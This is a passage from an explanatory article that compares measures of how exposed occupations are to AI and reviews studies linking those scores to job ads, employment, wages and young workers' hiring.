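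The May 2019 draft also used patents from an October 2017 copy of Google's database, which predates the spread of large language models. A researcher can rerun the method on newer patents without hiring raters, but studies that use Webb's published scores still rely on the older ones.

Word pairs can match by accident. Webb cites elevator installers, whose robot exposure his method overstates. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated accidents, since 92% of occupations have more than 15 pairs, but it won't remove errors that affect a whole kind of work, such as installing machinery.

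A more basic limit is that automation doesn't have to copy what a worker does. Webb observes that a railway might replace its ticket inspectors with ticket barriers rather than with humanoid robots that walk through the train. Comparing task descriptions would not find that match. The score also can't capture new tasks that AI creates for people. Webb suggests reversing the method to look in patents for capabilities that no existing occupation uses, but that would reveal new things for machines to do, which may not lead to work for people.

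### Replacing word pairs with language models

Later researchers have tried to match meanings instead of words. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) compares more than 11 million patents with O\*NET's tasks using word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Two texts can then match without sharing a word. But word embeddings ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "data entry and analysis" from "analysis of entry data" (Septiandri and colleagues' example).

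Their own measure, AI Impact, uses a language model that converts a whole text into one list of numbers. They apply it to 17,879 tasks and to the titles and abstracts of 24,758 US patents from 2015 to 2022, then score each task by its similarity to the closest patent. They count the top tenth of tasks as affected, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists rank highest, with 16 of 25 tasks affected, a score of 0.64. Like the percentile cutoff for SML, this cutoff fixes the overall share of affected tasks in advance.

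In both rankings, jobs that involve operating complex equipment are exposed and jobs that involve dealing with people are not. Power dispatchers score high on both. The rankings differ most on non-routine manual work, which Septiandri and colleagues say Webb's method rates as highly exposed, perhaps because of coarse matches. In their ranking, short-order cooks, floor sanders and pile driver operators are near the bottom.

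It isn't clear that their matches are better. They list tasks of precision agriculture technicians for which their method found patents and Webb's found none. For maintaining sensors, their closest match is a patent for checking a vehicle's satellite location against its other sensors, which involves similar equipment but doesn't maintain it. Their method also matches mental health counselors' treatment plans with software for planning radiotherapy. Two of the researchers judged the relevance of 100 matches and agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show how many matches were good.

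Some results at the bottom of the ranking are also hard to believe. Proofreaders, insurance underwriters and brokerage clerks are among the 20 least affected occupations, although all three work mainly with text and records. Brokerage clerks are near the top of the SML ranking.

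## How the scores fare against data on jobs

Acemoglu and colleagues compared the three scores by occupation and pay and found that they disagree about who is exposed. Felten and colleagues' score is high for managers, professionals and office staff, and very low for service, production and construction workers. Webb's score rises steeply with wages but is low for office and sales work, which his separate software score covers instead. SML is high for office and sales work, low for professionals and most blue-collar workers, and has no systematic relationship with wages. An insurance sales office could therefore score high on SML and low on Webb's measure.

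### How the vacancy study works

Acemoglu and colleagues used job ads that Burning Glass Technologies, a data company, gathered from about 40,000 company websites and job boards between January 2010 and October 2018. The data cover roughly 1.1 million establishments. The researchers left out the information sector and professional and business services, because firms there often sell AI rather than just use it.

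An establishment's exposure is the average score of the occupations it advertised in 2010–12, weighted by the number of advertisements for each. Using this early mix keeps later hiring, including any change that AI caused, from altering the exposure measure. They then estimated:

**change in advertisements from 2010–12 to 2016–18 = β × exposure + controls + error**

Exposure is measured in standard deviations, so β is the difference in growth between establishments whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. One standard deviation on the Felten score is about the gap between finance and mining. The paper estimates β separately for AI vacancies, which ask for skills such as machine learning or computer vision, and for all other vacancies.

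This study uses the earlier Felten score, AI occupational impact, rather than the 2021 AIOE, which Steele and Cruz cite when they describe the study. The earlier score is not divided by the sum of weights, so the study's results may not carry over to AIOE.

Many establishments posted no AI vacancies, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but equals zero at zero. They interpreted the coefficients as percentages, which is only roughly right for AI vacancies. Going from no AI vacancies to one counts as growth of 88%, so an effect of 16% could mean that an extra 18 in every 100 establishments posted a single AI vacancy.

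### What happened to hiring

The table gives the effect of one standard deviation of exposure, in percent, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Felten and colleagues (earlier score) | Webb | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI vacancies** | | | |
| No controls | +15.96 (1.73) | +6.59 (1.13) | +3.76 (1.19) |
| Firm size, location and industry | +9.19 (1.21) | +3.21 (0.81) | −2.21 (0.96) |
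| Within firms | +16.53 (1.89) | +5.91 (1.27) | −3.04 (1.38) |
| Within firms, with share of sales and office jobs | +16.87 (1.86) | +1.14 (1.08) | +4.47 (1.34) |
| **Non-AI vacancies** | | | |
| No controls | −13.80 (4.22) | −17.24 (3.72) | +7.02 (3.13) |
| Firm size, location and industry | −11.90 (4.08) | −6.73 (3.01) | +2.05 (2.92) |
| Within firms | −4.81 (1.44) | −2.22 (0.93) | +0.95 (1.16) |
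| Within firms, with share of sales and office jobs | −4.04 (1.47) | +1.51 (0.98) | −3.01 (1.22) |

The notes to the published tables swap the labels for Webb and SML. The panel headings match the text, so they are the ones to follow.

Establishments that the Felten score rates as exposed advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, whichever controls were used. The fall in other jobs is about a third as large between branches of the same firm. Most of the raw difference is therefore between firms, and many things besides AI could explain that part. Adding Webb's software score as a control barely changes the Felten results, so ordinary computerization probably isn't the explanation.

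Webb's score gives a similar pattern, but both of its within-firm effects disappear when the researchers control for the share of sales and office jobs, which were declining for other reasons. The sign of the SML estimates depends on the set of controls.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that higher Felten scores went with more change in the skills employers asked for. Each additional standard deviation on the score was associated with 0.83 more dropped skill mentions per vacancy and 0.95 more added ones, compared with averages of 4.70 and 6.30, respectively.

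The timing gives some support to AI as the cause, since AI vacancies took off around 2015. With the Felten score and no controls, exposure had little effect on non-AI hiring between 2010 and 2014 (−1.86, standard error 4.77) and a large negative effect between 2014 and 2018 (−11.94, standard error 3.80). The contrast is clearer within firms, where the estimate fell from +0.39 in the first period to −5.21 in the second, with standard errors close to 1.

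Webb's score fits this timing less well. Without controls, its effect was already −7.51 (standard error 3.38) in 2010–14, before most of the growth in AI hiring. Within firms, the score follows the expected timing, so the early decline probably comes from differences between firms that have little to do with AI.

Burning Glass's count of job advertisements dipped between 2015 and 2017 relative to the official survey of job openings, which casts some doubt on the timing. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the dip to a difference in how the two sources count vacancies. If Burning Glass instead lost coverage, and lost more of it in exposed occupations, that loss would look like a fall in hiring.

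### From fewer advertisements to fewer jobs

The evidence for fewer jobs is much weaker than the evidence for fewer job advertisements. An establishment can post fewer advertisements without shrinking, for example because fewer people quit. To estimate employment, Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that 40% of workers leave each year and that employers fill a constant share of vacancies. They then estimated that a Felten score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2% fall in non-AI employment by 2018. The standard error is 4.66, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 2%.

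Establishments that adopted AI, as measured by their AI vacancies, hired more people for other jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues think that growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, which would hide any displacement. That is a good reason to study exposure instead of adoption, because exposure is based on an establishment's occupations in 2010–12, which can't result from later growth. But the Felten score explains less than 3% of the variation in AI vacancy growth, so the negative result concerns a small part of AI adoption.

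Firm-level data from after ChatGPT's release show a similar pattern. Steele and Cruz describe a 2026 study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial company Ramp and the analytics company Revelio Labs. The firms that spent the most on AI tools increased their headcount by 10.2%, mostly in entry-level roles, in the two years after they began buying them. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused the growth, since even these firms spent only about $33 per employee per month on the tools.

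### Why whole occupations and industries show no effect

Acemoglu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between exposure and employment in whole industries or occupations. They concluded that AI was still too small by 2018 to have a visible effect on the wider labor market. They roughly estimated that the AI adoption linked to exposure reduced non-AI hiring by about 1% in finance and 0.92% in manufacturing. Changes of that size could easily go unnoticed in standard employment data.

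This explanation is hard to test for industries because the data end in 2016, soon after AI hiring took off. The occupation data run to 2018. In those data, employment grew 0.51 percentage points a year faster in occupations with a Felten score one standard deviation higher, with a standard error of 0.35. This estimate makes it unlikely that their employment grew more than about 0.2 points a year slower, or 1.4% over eight years.

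That limit is well below the 7.2% fall estimated for establishments, although a standard deviation represents a different amount of exposure in each comparison. If the losses at exposed establishments were real, some of the work may have moved to less exposed ones. The labor-demand formula is consistent with such a shift because it leaves out gains and losses at competitors. The occupation estimates also compare only closely related occupations, so they would miss an effect that was equal across a whole group.

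The published wage results don't fully support the text's statement that exposed occupations showed no difference after 2010. In the table, wages grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation on the Felten score (standard error 0.06), or about 1.4% over eight years. The other two scores show no such effect, and one or two of the table's 27 estimates should be significant at the 5% level by chance, so this is weak evidence of slower wage growth.

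### Is it circular to prefer the scores that predict AI hiring?

Acemoglu and colleagues give more weight to the Felten and Webb scores because SML predicts AI hiring less reliably. The reasoning is sound in principle, because if establishments with high SML scores didn't adopt more AI, then AI adoption can hardly explain a change in their other hiring. It may look circular, since the Felten and Webb scores are also the ones with which they find lower non-AI hiring, but they chose between the scores using AI vacancies and drew their conclusion from non-AI hiring.

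AI vacancies are a weak measure of adoption because firms post them when they want their own specialists, but may post none when they buy a finished AI product. A test that uses them therefore favors scores that are high where firms develop AI in-house. Such firms may employ many managers and professionals for reasons unrelated to which tasks AI can do.

Whether Webb's score or SML performs better also depends on the controls, and only the Felten score keeps its advantage throughout. Within firms, with the share of sales and office jobs held constant, higher SML scores predict more AI vacancies and fewer other vacancies, the pattern displacement would produce, while Webb's score predicts neither.

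Acemoglu and colleagues argue that SML's results are weak because it includes tasks that machine learning could do in the near future, while the Felten and Webb scores cover what AI could already do. That could explain weak results before 2018, but it would be more convincing if SML had since predicted hiring better than the other scores. The contrast with Webb is also doubtful, because Webb presents his measure as a leading indicator.

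### AI exposure or cognitive work?

The success of the Felten score (AIOE) may have another explanation. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that the score mostly measures how much cognitive work an occupation involves. This criticism concerns construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is named after. Rai makes the same criticism of a newer measure by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

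Rai compared these measures and Webb's score with indices of cognitive and manual work across 773 occupations:

| Correlation with | AIOE | Eloundou and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-ability index | +0.85 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
| AIOE | – | +0.86 | +0.03 |

A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind AIOE, so the choice of applications matters little. AIOE and the Eloundou measure both rise with wages, but these relationships become negative once Rai controls for cognitive content.

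If AI is better at cognitive work than at manual work, a good score should correlate with cognitive work, so a high correlation doesn't by itself make a score wrong. Part of AIOE's correlation also comes from how it is built, since it averages ratings of abilities. But when researchers use the score to explain changes in employment, anything else that affects cognitive jobs, such as a slump in office hiring, will look like an effect of AI. Controlling for cognitive content would help, but with a correlation of 0.85, only about 28% of the variation in AIOE would remain.

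Webb's score avoids this problem because nobody judges whether AI relates to reasoning or comprehension. Steele and Cruz say the score favors innovations that depend on hardware, which developers are more likely to patent. Rai does not test whether the score is a valid measure of AI exposure, and Webb's historical tests covered only robots and software.

### Unemployment and hours after ChatGPT

Later researchers have used the scores to look for effects of generative AI. In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compared five exposure measures, including AIOE and Webb's score. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers with the highest AIOE scores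 and by 0.94 points among the fifth with the lowest. Exposed workers also weren't leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations at unusual rates.

The other measures gave broadly similar results. With two that used language models to rate the tasks, unemployment rose about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so it can miss some of the effect on new graduates. A graduate who worked in a café and can't find a first job as a programmer counts as an unemployed café worker.

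Using the same survey, Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found instead that higher exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. They measured exposure by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of AI development. By GPT-4o's ratings, average exposure across 513 occupations rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 64% with reasoning models.

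Dominski and Lee's scores also suggest that a fixed ranking can go out of date quickly. Exposure rose by 42 points for writers and authors but by only 8 for locksmiths between the stage before ChatGPT and the stage when models could handle images. However, they had the same two models rate every stage, including future AI agents, so the changes are the models' estimates and not measurements of progress.

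These ratings also depend on the model used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and their agreement was as low as 57%. Estimated effects on county employment ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. So replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem of unreliable raters.

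Records of how people use AI don't rely on opinions, but they have other problems as a benchmark for the older scores. Steele and Cruz found that about 85% of O\*NET tasks had no associated queries in a week of Claude usage, which could mean that AI can't do them or that the people who do them don't use Claude. Estimates also depend on which users the data cover. Yin and Ogut (2026) found employment effects with opposite signs in data from consumers and businesses using the same company's AI, and reweighting the data to match the US workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%.

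### Young workers and the dispute over timing

In recent data, the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations is largest among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. Their main exposure measure is the one by Eloundou and colleagues. From November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

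Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that it persists with other exposure measures, including SML and AIOE. The AIOE result adds little evidence because AIOE and the Eloundou measure correlate at 0.86. The SML result is more informative, since SML ranks professionals much lower.

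The gap shrinks with controls for education, as one would expect from Rai's criticism, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. A summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The results are presented as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

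Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) dispute the link to AI in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. When they allowed for a stronger response to interest rates in exposed occupations, exposure had no significant additional effect after the release. The pattern held with several other exposure scores. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a decline that also began before ChatGPT's release.

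In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued that existing evidence doesn't support interest rates as the reason for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In their August revision, they add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, so the later decline wasn't just a correction of pandemic hiring.

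The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Unemployment insurance records mostly cover people who have lost a job, and the payroll data show no comparable gap for experienced workers either. The LinkedIn evidence is a more direct challenge because it concerns new graduates. Given that evidence, generative AI is unlikely to have started the decline in their hiring, but the LinkedIn job records end in December 2024, so they can't explain why the payroll gap has kept growing since.
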